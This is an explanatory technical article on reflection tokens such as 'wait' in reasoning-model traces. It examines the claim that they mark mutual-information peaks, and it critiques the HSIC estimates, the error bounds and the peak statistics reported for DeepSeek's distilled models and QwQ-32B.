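# Reflection Tokens such as "Wait" as Information Peaks in Reasoning Traces

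## Reflection tokens and the claims made about them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Much of this working, called the reasoning trace, reads like someone talking to themselves, with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" between the equations. Researchers call these words reflection tokens, among other names, because they usually mark doubt, a check or a change of course.

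Reflection tokens became a research subject in 2025. OpenAI had kept the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, private. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. Researchers have since disagreed about whether "wait" marks a moment that helps a model reach the right answer or is mostly a stylistic habit learned from its training text.

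### One trace, two uses of "wait"

Take an invented problem. A teacher buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 17 pencils. How many does she have left? A model might write:

> Three boxes of 24 make 62 pencils. She gives away 17, and 62 − 17 = 45. Wait, 3 × 24 is 72, not 62. So she has 72 − 17 = 55 left. Wait, let me check that. 55 + 17 = 72, and 72 is 3 × 24. Yes, 55.

The first "Wait" comes before a real correction, from 45 to 55. The second opens a re-check of a result that was already right. That re-check is idle, meaning only that it changed nothing. Checking every sum may still be a worthwhile habit, even if most sums turn out to be correct.

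Re-checks that don't change the answer are easy to find in real traces. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how much fibre a robe needs, given 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model soon arrives at 3 bolts. It then reconsiders what "half that much" might refer to three times, introducing the re-checks with "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively", and gets 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this kind of repeated reconsideration "rumination".

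### Tokens, hidden states and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Wait" at the start of a sentence and "wait" in the middle of one are usually different tokens. A study that counts the word therefore has to group its spellings together, as *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does.

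Inside the model, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers. The model passes this vector through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes it in the light of the text so far. The vector at one position is the hidden state. There is one for every layer, but the one from the last layer has a special role, because the model predicts the next token from it. It does so by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If *h* is the last hidden state, the logits are *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are numbers that the model learned in training. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

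$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *T* is the sampling temperature, which can be set by whoever runs the model. Suppose that after "62 − 17 = 45." the only possible next tokens are "So", with a logit of 2, and "Wait", with a logit of 1. The model writes "Wait" 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, which in practice means always taking the most likely token, it never writes "Wait" here.

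The same model can produce different traces under different settings, and the studies used different settings. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose results started much of the debate, fixed the temperature at 0. DeepSeek tested its models at a temperature of 0.6 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), after finding that always choosing the most likely token made long traces more repetitive.

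In the notation of Qian and colleagues, a token's hidden state is computed from the text before that token. The state "at" a "Wait" is therefore the state from which the model generates the word, not the state after it has processed the word as input.

### How the models are made

Results about reflection tokens differ with the way developers trained the model, and four types come up again and again.

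A base model is a network that a developer has pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Some developers add a late stage, called mid-training, on selected data that may include reasoning traces. We can therefore infer from the word "base" which later training steps a model has not been through, but very little about its training data. DeepSeek describes its pretraining data as ordinary web pages and e-books, and adds that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

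A distilled model learns from the traces of another model. The developer collects traces, usually keeps those that end in a correct answer, and trains the student to predict them token by token, a method called supervised fine-tuning. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning traces, to train models from the Qwen and Llama families. Most of the students began as base models, but the largest began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek did not put these students through reinforcement learning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the students outperformed its attempts to train smaller models directly with reinforcement learning.

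A distilled model learns to imitate everything in its training traces, including re-checks, whether or not they help. One of the sample traces that DeepSeek prints from its fine-tuning data contains the derivation of a formula, then "Wait, that seems too simplified", then a review of five steps that finds no errors.

An RL-trained model has gone through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the more successful ones likelier. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. On mathematics a simple rule compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward *r*. Answer *i* then gets the advantage

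$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right traces more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, and the advantage applies to the whole trace. If the pencil trace were one of the 4 right ones, both of its "Waits" would get the same advantage, although one corrected the sum and the other did nothing.

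Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are wrong, because none of them differs from the mean. RL of this kind therefore needs a starting model that already gets some answers right, a condition that *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) states explicitly. RL may still do more than repeat what the starting model can do, since thousands of small updates may add up to a large change.

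Developers used to routinely fine-tune a model before RL because a base model's answers can be disorganised or incoherent. Zero-RL skips that step and applies RL directly to the base model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) explains that "zero" refers to the base model. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it a template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second, rewarded correctness and format, and trained it for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a more recent use of zero-RL, on a trillion-parameter model. The model's developers then fine-tuned the original base model on shortened traces from that first run before continuing with RL, so only the first stage is strictly zero-RL.

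DeepSeek-R1 is not a zero-RL model, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational traces before running RL. DeepSeek then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on the 800,000 samples, and ran RL again. Human annotators corrected some of the early traces. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that the human-sounding turns in R1's traces may owe a lot to the choice of data.

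Imitation is the obvious explanation when a distilled model writes "wait", but DeepSeek-R1 could have picked up the habit from imitation or RL, and we cannot determine which from the finished model. Zero-RL comes closest to a clean test of what RL adds, provided that the base model had not already learned the habit from its training text.

### Word, state, behaviour and gain

A "wait" in a trace can be evidence of four things, and a good part of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

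Anyone with the text of a reasoning trace can count reflection tokens, though researchers do not all count the same words. DeepSeek had three experts draw up a list of ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "however" and "check". Kou and colleagues track "wait" and, in one test, group it with words like "hmm" and "actually". They acknowledge that such counts measure only the form of the word, and that a model can reflect without writing it.

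Qian and colleagues use a broader set, which they call thinking tokens. They looked for points in the trace where the hidden state has an unusually strong statistical link with the correct answer, and noted which tokens the model was predicting there. After they dropped punctuation and other tokens with little meaning, fifteen remained: So, Let, Hmm, I, Okay, First, Wait, But, Now, Then, Since, Therefore, If, Maybe and To. "Wait" and "Hmm" are clearly reflection tokens, and "But" and "Maybe" arguably are too. The others mostly open a step or link it to the last one, as "So" does in the pencil trace. A finding about thinking tokens as a group may therefore have little to do with reflection, since banning "So", "Let" and "If" also removes much of the ordinary vocabulary of mathematics.

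The word "Wait" may reflect a state inside the model, some pattern in the hidden state that distinguishes this point in the trace from others. Either can occur without the other. The model may be in a state that makes "Wait" quite likely and still, by chance, write "So", or "Wait" may be there because a researcher typed it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the research company Essential AI, describes a model partway through pretraining that had to find an input to a short program, given the output, and simply copied the output as its answer. The researchers added "Wait," to the end of this attempt and gave it back to the model, which wrote that it had made a mistake and produced a better input. The correction was real, but the model had not chosen the word "Wait", so the word is not evidence about the model's state before it.

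Behaviour is what the model does next, such as finding an error, testing a result or trying another method. Essential AI separates explicit reflection, where the text identifies and addresses a mistake, from implicit reflection, where the model starts from faulty reasoning and reaches the right answer without mentioning the fault. Reflection can therefore occur without a word such as "Wait", but this is true by definition, because Essential AI counts every correct answer after faulty reasoning as one kind of reflection or the other. Even a model that ignored the faulty steps and solved the problem afresh, or guessed correctly, would count as reflecting.

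The last of the four is a gain in accuracy. Essential AI also separates this from behaviour, reporting both how often a model reflects explicitly and how often it does so and answers correctly. A model that reflects can identify a mistake and then make another, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even when a correction succeeds, as with the first "Wait" in the pencil trace, the word may not have caused it. The model might have written "No, 3 × 24 is 72" and arrived at 55 anyway. Testing whether the word made a difference requires running the model with and without it on many problems and comparing the scores.

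### Two claims and who disputes them

The first claim is that hidden states at reflection tokens are information peaks and that accuracy depends on these tokens. At an information peak, the hidden state has unusually high mutual information with the correct answer, so knowing one removes much of the uncertainty about the other. Qian and colleagues make this claim about their wider set of thinking tokens. Those on the other side include Wang and colleagues (2025) and Kang and colleagues (2025), whom Kou and colleagues cite for evidence that the words, or the reflections they introduce, have less effect than they seem to.

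This claim goes from a model's hidden state to a gain in performance, and each step in between needs its own evidence. A hidden state could contain a lot of information about the answer even if the word that follows has no effect on whether the model reaches it.

The second claim is that RL creates the behaviour these words express. DeepSeek bases this claim on DeepSeek-R1-Zero and an "aha moment" in training when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Essential AI disputes that RL creates the behaviour, which it looks for in models that have had no RL. Kou and colleagues dispute that RL creates the use of the word. The word and the behaviour are separate questions, because a model might start to use "wait" more often without checking its work any better, or might already have been checking its work for a long time using other words.

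Almost all the evidence on both claims comes from open models because the studies needed access that closed models do not offer. Qian and colleagues needed a model's weights, its learned numbers, to read its hidden states. Essential AI and Kou and colleagues needed checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which few developers release. Marjanović and colleagues needed full traces. The models are therefore fairly small. Qian and colleagues used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest model in the RL runs that Kou and colleagues examined has 32 billion, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the problems are mathematical because a rule can check the answers. Kou and colleagues say they have not tested RL at the scale of the leading commercial models or in other subjects and languages.

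## Mutual information with the correct answer: definition, estimate and link to error

Qian and colleagues find information peaks by estimating the mutual information between each step of a reasoning trace and the correct answer. They use two theorems to argue that higher mutual information means fewer errors. What we can infer about accuracy from a peak therefore depends on the quality of the estimate and the theorems' assumptions.

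### Mutual information in bits

Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight equally likely. In binary these are the three-digit strings from 000 to 111, so finding the answer means settling three yes-or-no questions. The entropy of the answer, the standard measure of uncertainty, is 3 bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) = 3$$

Now suppose that a hidden state *X* reveals the first two binary digits and nothing about the third. Two candidates remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, written *H*(*Y* | *X*). Mutual information (MI) is the reduction in uncertainty:

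$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = 3 - 1 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

MI is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of the answer.

Conditional mutual information, *I*(*Y*; *X*₂ | *X*₁), is what a second state adds for someone who already has the first. If both states reveal the first digit, each has 1 bit of MI with the answer, but the second adds nothing to the first. The opposite can happen too. Suppose one state contains the result of a coin flip, and another records only whether that flip matches the third digit. Neither is any use alone, but together they give the digit. A chain rule covers all these cases:

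$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = I(Y; X_1) + I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1)$$

### One question, many questions

All of these quantities need a probability distribution over answers, but a single question has only one correct answer. For the pencil problem it is 55, so the answer's entropy is zero and no hidden state can reduce it. Sampling a thousand traces for the same problem doesn't help, because the correct answer is the same for all of them. Yet Qian and colleagues draw a separate curve for each trace.

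Pointwise mutual information scores a single pair. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often *x* and *y* occur together and how often they would if they were independent. In *Pointwise HSIC*, Yokoi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) derived a similar score from the kernel measure that Qian and colleagues use. But a pointwise score also depends on a population of pairs. If the population contains only one question, the score is log 1, or zero.

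With many questions the answer does have some entropy, but the MI could still be at its maximum from the start. A mathematical question determines its answer, so if every question leads to a slightly different hidden state, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the question from the state and solve it. The MI between state and answer would then equal *H*(*Y*), the highest possible value, before the model has written a word. It would stay there at every step where the states still differ, so there would be no peaks. Hidden states consist of thousands of numbers, so it's hard to see why two different questions would produce exactly the same one.

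What can change along a trace is how easily the answer can be read from the state. Usable information, also called V-information, measures this. First choose a family *V* of permitted readouts, for example all linear classifiers. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average value of −log₂ *q* that any readout in the family can achieve, where *q* is the probability it gives to the right answer after seeing *X*. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the same for readouts that don't see *X*. Then

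$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

In the example with eight answers, suppose the best linear readout gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 at the start of the trace and 1/2 later. Usable information then rises from 0 to 2 bits. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary MI.

Unlike ordinary MI, usable information can increase through computation. "3 boxes of 24, less 17" already fixes the answer at 55, but a linear readout would probably not recover 55 until the model had done the multiplication. Peaks of the kind Qian and colleagues describe make sense as peaks in something like usable information, but their definition and theorems are about ordinary MI.

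### The kernel estimate

Mutual information is very hard to estimate for long vectors because many classical methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Qian and colleagues cite this difficulty as their reason for using a stand-in, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

HSIC starts from *n* paired samples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). A kernel function gives every two *x* samples a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 to identical samples and a score close to 0 to distant ones:

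$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The scores for the *x* samples fill an *n* × *n* matrix *K*ₓ, and the scores for the *y* samples fill another, *K*ᵧ. A centring matrix *H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ then removes the row and column averages. (This *H* is a matrix and has nothing to do with entropy.) The estimate is

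$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is high when samples with similar *x* also tend to have similar *y*. The exact HSIC, which the formula approaches as *n* grows, is zero if and only if the variables are independent, as *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) notes.

The smallest possible case shows how much depends on the bandwidth. With two samples, let *a* be the similarity between the two *x* values and *b* the similarity between the two *y* values. The formula reduces to

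$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose the samples are 100 apart in both variables. With a bandwidth of 50, *a* and *b* are both exp(−2), or 0.135, and the estimate is about 0.75. With a bandwidth of 400, they are both about 0.97, and the estimate is about 0.0009. The first estimate is nearly 800 times the second, though the data are the same. Qian and colleagues chose their bandwidth by a grid search from 50 to 400 and don't state what the search optimised.

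The two-sample formula also gives a positive number for any two samples that differ in both variables, even if the variables are unrelated. Larger samples reduce this problem, but an extreme bandwidth brings it back. If the bandwidth is so narrow that every sample resembles only itself, the estimate is 1/(*n* − 1) whatever the data. If it is so wide that all samples look alike, the estimate is close to zero. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, call this kind of failure kernel collapse. To avoid it, they fixed the bandwidth at 50 for two Qwen models and used the median distance between the hidden states in each trace for a Llama model.

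A single bandwidth also treats every coordinate of the vector alike. If only a few of several thousand coordinates carry information about the answer, differences in the others can outweigh differences in those few. *Learning Adaptive Kernels for Statistical Independence Tests* proposes kernels that learn which coordinates matter, and reports that they do better than kernels with only an adjustable width.

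### What are the samples?

A trace has one hidden state at step *t*, and a question has one reference solution. With only this pair, *n* is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so something else must serve as the samples.

Neither the June 2025 version of Qian and colleagues' paper nor the NeurIPS version defines *n*. The description of their released code names a script for computing the curves, but doesn't explain what the script counts as a sample. It is therefore unclear what the samples were, and the few possibilities would give the peaks quite different meanings.

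The samples are probably not different questions, because Qian and colleagues report separate curves for different problems. They ran 100 randomly chosen problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. Comparing the states at step 200 across all 100 problems would give one value for step 200, shared by all the traces. Sampling across questions is the textbook use of HSIC, however, and *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, an earlier paper they cite for their method, estimates HSIC over a dataset of activations.

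The samples might instead be the coordinates of the vectors. A state and a solution vector with 4,096 coordinates each give 4,096 pairs of numbers, so every step of every trace can have its own value. Yauw and colleagues hint at this reading when they say they follow the HSIC implementation of Qian and colleagues "with a 512-dimensional subsample" of the final hidden state. Using fewer coordinates would save computation if each one added a row to the kernel matrices. But the subsample could also just be a way to shorten the vectors, and the median rule that Yauw and colleagues use for Llama measures distances between whole states, which would be the wrong distances if the samples were single coordinates.

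If the coordinates are the samples, HSIC measures how much two vectors resemble each other. At a wide bandwidth the estimate is approximately

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h_t, h_y)^2}{\sigma^4}$$

where *h*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *h*ᵧ is the vector for the reference solution, and the covariance runs over coordinates. A peak would be a step where the two vectors are unusually well aligned. They might be aligned because the model has worked out something that is also in the solution. But a duller explanation is possible. Qian and colleagues obtain *h*ᵧ by feeding the solution to the model without the question, and don't specify the position from which they take the vector. If it is the last position, *h*ᵧ is a state from which the model would be likely to start a new sentence, and the states that produce "So", "Let" and "Wait" might resemble it for that reason alone.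 The papers contain no test of this.

*Think or Not?* (2025) describes another way to get samples from one question, which is to have a language model paraphrase each reference solution ten times. It then computes HSIC between the generated and correct reasoning, with the median distance as the bandwidth. The paraphrases differ only in wording. If they are written independently of the traces, the exact HSIC between the two for a fixed question is zero, and any dependence the estimate shows is due to chance or to how the samples were paired.

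The number of samples, *n*, also affects precision. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* (Szabó and Kalinke, 2024) shows that the error of existing HSIC estimators shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many samples halve the error, and that no estimator can improve on this rate. Without knowing *n*, readers can't tell how large a jump in the curve must be to stand out from estimation error. This rate may not apply if the samples are coordinates, because coordinates are not independent draws.

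### Values above the maximum

There is also a mismatch between the printed formula and the printed results. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate can never exceed 1.

Because *HH* = *H*, the trace in the formula equals tr(*AB*), where *A* = *HK*ₓ*H* and *B* = *HK*ᵧ*H*. Both matrices are positive semidefinite (they have no negative eigenvalues), so tr(*AB*) is at most tr(*A*) × tr(*B*). Every sample has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the diagonal of *K*ₓ adds up to *n*. Centring reduces this trace by the sum of all the entries of *K*ₓ divided by *n*. The sum of all the entries is at least *n*, because the diagonal contributes *n* and no other entry is negative. So tr(*A*) is at most *n* − 1, and the same argument gives the same bound for tr(*B*). Their product is therefore at most (*n* − 1)², and dividing by (*n* − 1)² shows that the formula's value is at most 1.

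In June 2025 Qian and colleagues reported whole-trace averages of up to 4.04. Their conference version has the same estimator, kernel and averages. The averages above 1 can't have come from the formula as printed, so either the calculation included a scaling step that neither version describes, or it used a different formula.

This need not affect which steps count as peaks. Qian and colleagues define a peak relative to the other values in the same trace, so multiplying the whole curve by a positive constant does not move the peaks. Comparisons between models are less reliable. The averages are all above 1 for Qwen models and all below 0.13 for Llama models, but this does not show that Qwen's states are tens of times more informative, since a different bandwidth or scaling factor could produce a gap of that size. The values are also not in bits, even though Qian and colleagues label them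 as MI.

### Two bounds on the error rate

The theorems concern exact mutual information, so the problems with the estimate don't affect them. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer *ŷ* differs from the correct answer *y*, and let *R* be the uncertainty about *y* that remains after all the hidden states of the trace:

$$R = H(y) - \sum_{j=1}^{T} I(y; h_j \mid h_{<j})$$

Each term in the sum is the information that state *j* adds to the states before it. By the chain rule, the whole sum is the MI between the answer and the complete sequence of states. Qian and colleagues prove that

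$$\frac{R - H_b(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{Y}| - 1)} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{R}{2}$$

where |𝒴| is the number of possible answers and *H*_b(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*.

The lower bound is a version of Fano's inequality, as the conference version acknowledges. If you know the model's answer, learning whether it is correct resolves at most *H*_b(*p*) bits of uncertainty about *y*, where *p* is the probability that it is wrong. If it is wrong, you need at most log₂(|𝒴| − 1) more bits to pick out the correct answer from the others. So the uncertainty about *y*, given the model's answer, is at most *H*_b(*p*) + *p* log₂(|𝒴| − 1). This uncertainty must also be at least *R*, because the model computes its answer from its hidden states, and the answer therefore can't contain more information about *y* than they do. Combining these two limits and rearranging gives the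 bound.

The upper bound comes from choosing the most probable answer given the states. This choice is wrong with probability 1 − max *pᵢ*. With two candidates, that is the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most half the entropy in bits. The smaller probability and half the entropy are equal when one candidate is certain and when the two are tied, and the entropy curve lies above the straight line between those points. Qian and colleagues extend this to more candidates by induction, merging two candidates into one and then adding back the uncertainty between them. Averaging over the possible states gives an upper bound of *R*/2 on the error.

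Take the eight equally likely answers again, and suppose the states supply 2 of the 3 bits, which leaves *R* = 1. The upper bound is 0.5. The lower bound has *p* on both sides, so it has to be solved numerically:

$$2.81\,p + H_b(p) \ge 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge 0.14 \text{ (approximately)}$$

Both extremes can occur with the same 2 bits of mutual information. If the states reveal two of the answer's three binary digits and give no information about the third, the best guess is wrong half the time. If the states point to one answer with a probability of about 0.86, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven, the remaining uncertainty is also 1 bit, but the best guess is wrong only 14% of the time.

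Both bounds on the error rate fall as the sum rises, but the error rate itself can still rise. At 2.2 bits, the bounds are about 0.11 and 0.4, so a model could go from 2 bits and an error rate of 0.14 to 2.2 bits and an error rate of 0.4 without violating either theorem. The theorems therefore don't establish Qian and colleagues' conclusion that a model with a higher sum is more likely to be right.

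The upper bound also rules out no error rate unless *R* is below 2 bits. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that Qian and colleagues use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If all were equally likely, the entropy would be just under 10 bits, and the bound would allow any error rate until the states had supplied about 8 of them.

The conference version defines the correct answer *y* as the worked steps together with the final solution. Taken literally, this makes *p* the probability that the model fails to reproduce the whole reference solution, so a model that reached 55 by a different route would count as wrong. If *y* is only the final answer, the theorems are about ordinary accuracy, but the MI is still estimated from the full solution, which is a different variable from the *y* in the theorems.

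### From a peak to a better score

Qian and colleagues can link a peak in the HSIC curve to better accuracy only if HSIC tracks mutual information, the peak increases the sum in the theorems, and the model makes good use of the information in its states.

HSIC and MI are both zero exactly when two variables are independent, but they measure dependence differently. Suppose the answer has two equally likely values, and the hidden state is one fixed vector for the first value and another for the second. The MI is 1 bit however far apart the vectors are. In a large sample, the HSIC estimate is about (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/4, where *a* is the kernel value between the two state vectors and *b* is the kernel value between the two answers. Because *a* depends on the distance between the state vectors, so does the estimate. With a bandwidth of 400, increasing that distance from 100 to 200 nearly quadruples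 it. A step could therefore have a higher HSIC estimate because its states are more spread out, even if they carry no more information about the answer.

This sensitivity may be partly an advantage of HSIC. With a wide bandwidth, HSIC responds mainly to linear relationships, and if a state has a strong linear relationship to the answer, a simple readout could recover some information about the answer from it. HSIC over many questions might therefore be a better guide to usable information than exact MI, which would probably be flat along the trace. But the theorems don't apply to usable information, so interpreting HSIC this way gives up the link to error that they were supposed to provide.

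The curve's height at a step does not determine how much that step adds to the sum in the theorems. The curve plots the information in each state alone, *I*(*y*; *h*ⱼ), while the sum counts only what is new given the earlier states. Suppose the state at step 10 reveals the first binary digit of the answer, the state at step 20 reveals the second, and the state at step 40 reveals both. Step 40 is the peak, with 2 bits, but adds nothing to the sum. In the coin-flip example, a state with no information of its own adds a whole bit when combined with what came before it.

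DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model with the average of 4.04, had traces of about 511 steps in this experiment. If the values were bits, they would add up to more than 2,000 per trace, but an AIME answer contains at most 10, so nearly all of the total would have to be repetition. In an appendix to the conference version, Qian and colleagues accept that the true sum can't exceed *H*(*y*). They limit their argument to traces of a fixed length, for which peaks "may lead to" a higher sum, and suggest an additional term for the noise that builds up in longer traces. Fixing the length doesn't remove the repetition, however, because two traces of equal length can repeat themselves to different degrees.

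The proof of the upper bound makes the strongest assumption about the model, which is that it always gives the most probable answer given its hidden states, as an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would. By the earlier point about questions and answers, if the first hidden state already differs from question to question, it contains all *H*(*y*) bits. The sum then reaches its maximum at the first step, *R* is zero, and the upper bound implies that the model never makes a mistake. This would be true of the ideal reasoner, which could identify the question and solve it, but a real model can have 3 × 24 in its context and still write 62 instead of 72.

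The lower bound on error holds for any model, not just an ideal reasoner. It implies that a model must make errors if its states lack information about the answer, but having plenty of information doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid them.

A more modest bound is available for real models. Suppose that at the end of its trace the model gives the right answer a probability *q*, and then writes whichever answer it considers most probable. It can be wrong only if *q* is at most 1/2, in which case −log₂ *q* is at least 1. The error rate is therefore no higher than the average of −log₂ *q* over questions:

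$$p \le \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q]$$

This bound replaces the ideal reasoner with the model's own readout, so it is stated in terms of usable information. It applies to the state from which the model answers. Information at a peak 300 tokens earlier would lower the error rate only if the model carried it forward and used it, which HSIC values can't show.

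## Where the peaks fall and how stable they are

The positions of the peaks are more reliable than their heights because the scale of the HSIC curves is uncertain. Qian and colleagues reported the peaks in June 2025, and Yauw and colleagues repeated the measurement about a year later, covering more subjects and taking several samples per problem.

### Six models and 100 problems

Qian and colleagues tested five of DeepSeek's distilled models and QwQ-32B, from the Qwen team. They used 100 problems from the MATH training set and took the hidden states from each model's last layer.

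To decide which steps are peaks, they used the statistician John Tukey's rule for outliers. Sort the values from one trace, and let *Q*₁ be the value a quarter of the way up and *Q*₃ the value three quarters of the way up. The distance between them is the interquartile range, or IQR. Step *t* is a peak if

$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

If the middle half of a trace's values lies between 2 and 3, for example, any step above 4.5 is a peak.

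| Model | Peaks per trace | Steps per trace | Share of steps | Longest gap between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.57 | 507.97 | 0.5% | 153 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.54 | 511.03 | 4.8% | 69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.30 | 510.09 | 3.6% | 86 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.82 | 511.22 | 2.1% | 138 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.41 | 489.80 | 1.1% | 168 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.60 | 512.00 | 3.2% | 93 |

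All figures are averages over traces. Qian and colleagues note that peaks are rare and unevenly spaced, and suggest they may occur at key moments in the reasoning.

Peaks are rare largely because of the rule that defines them. In a normal distribution, 0.35% of values lie above Tukey's upper limit, and in an exponential distribution 4.8% do. The share of peaks in each of the six models falls between these figures, yet neither distribution contains a separate group of high values. The share of peaks therefore can't show whether these steps differ in kind from the others or are just the top end of a continuous range.

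The uneven spacing is also close to what chance would produce. If 24 or 25 peaks were scattered at random over 511 steps, the longest gap would average about 75 steps. The longest gap in the distilled Llama-8B model is 69 steps.

### The first 512 tokens

The average trace lengths are suspiciously similar, and the average for Llama-70B is exactly 512.00 tokens. A hundred traces that ended naturally would be unlikely to average an exact power of two. Most likely, Qian and colleagues stopped generation at 512 tokens and every Llama-70B trace reached that limit. They don't mention a limit for this experiment, so this is an inference from the averages.

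Other results support this. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues tested the distilled Llama-8B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much easier than those in MATH. Its accuracy levelled off only when it could write more than 1,024 tokens. Yauw and colleagues gave the distilled Qwen-14B model up to 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, and its median trace was 878 tokens long.

The peaks probably come from the openings of traces, where a model restates the problem and starts on a plan. Many of the traces probably stopped before reaching an answer. "Okay", "First" and "Let" fit naturally in an opening, while "Wait" usually introduces an objection to an earlier statement. Complete traces might have a larger share of "Wait" peaks, but these data can't show whether they do. The known peaks might also change in complete traces, because the quartiles depend on every value in the trace,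 and an outlier among 512 steps may not be one among 5,000.

### How a peak gets its word

Each HSIC value is computed for a vector. To find the matching token at a peak, Qian and colleagues pass the peak state through the model's output layer and take the most probable token. At temperature 0, this is the token the model writes next.

A "Wait" peak therefore occurs in the model's state before it writes the word, so any information about the answer in that state comes from the question, the text so far and the model's own computation, not from writing "Wait".

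This method also records only the most probable token at each peak. In the earlier example, the model gives "So" a probability of 73% and "Wait" 27%, so if that state were a peak, it would count as a "So" peak. A nearly identical state with "Wait" at 51% and "So" at 49% would count as a "Wait" peak. Counts of peak words may therefore make very similar states look like different kinds of event.

"So", "Wait", "Let" and "Hmm" also tend to open sentences, so they usually come right after the model finishes a sentence or line. A peak just before one of them might be related to reflection or to starting a new sentence. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare states before "Wait" with states before other sentence openings.

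### Which words, and how common they are anyway

Qian and colleagues list "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay" among the frequent peak words for four of the models (Llama-8B, Qwen-14B, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B). For Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built on a base model specialised in mathematics, they list "So", "The", "Let", "To", "and" and "Since". For QwQ-32B, they list "To", "the", "we" and "Let".

"Wait" is in none of these lists. Qian and colleagues name it as an example when they describe their charts of the 30 most common peak tokens. They also put it seventh in their list of fifteen thinking tokens, but they don't say that the list is ordered by frequency. "Hmm" is a better example than "Wait" of a typical reflection token at a peak.

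The four models that share "Hmm" and "Okay" all learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they are not four independent confirmations. QwQ-32B is the only model from outside that family, and none of its listed words is a reflection token.

In their conference version, Qian and colleagues added GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The peak words on GPQA were largely the same as on MATH. On MedQA, "Let", "So" and "But" were again prominent, but so were "Admin", "Perform", "She" and "He". "Admin" is presumably the first piece of "Administer". "She" and "He" often open sentences about a patient and hardly seem like words of reflection.

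Neither version describes a correction for how common each word is in the traces. The distilled Llama-8B model had about 2,450 peaks, or 4.8% of its steps. Suppose, with invented counts, that it wrote "The" 1,000 times, 48 of them at peaks, and "Wait" 100 times, 24 of them at peaks. "The" would appear twice as often as "Wait" in a chart of peak words, even though "The" was at a peak only as often as expected by chance (4.8% of its uses) and "Wait" was at a peak five times as often as that. If the model had instead written "Wait" 500 times, the same 24 peaks would be no more than expected by chance, but the chart would look the same.

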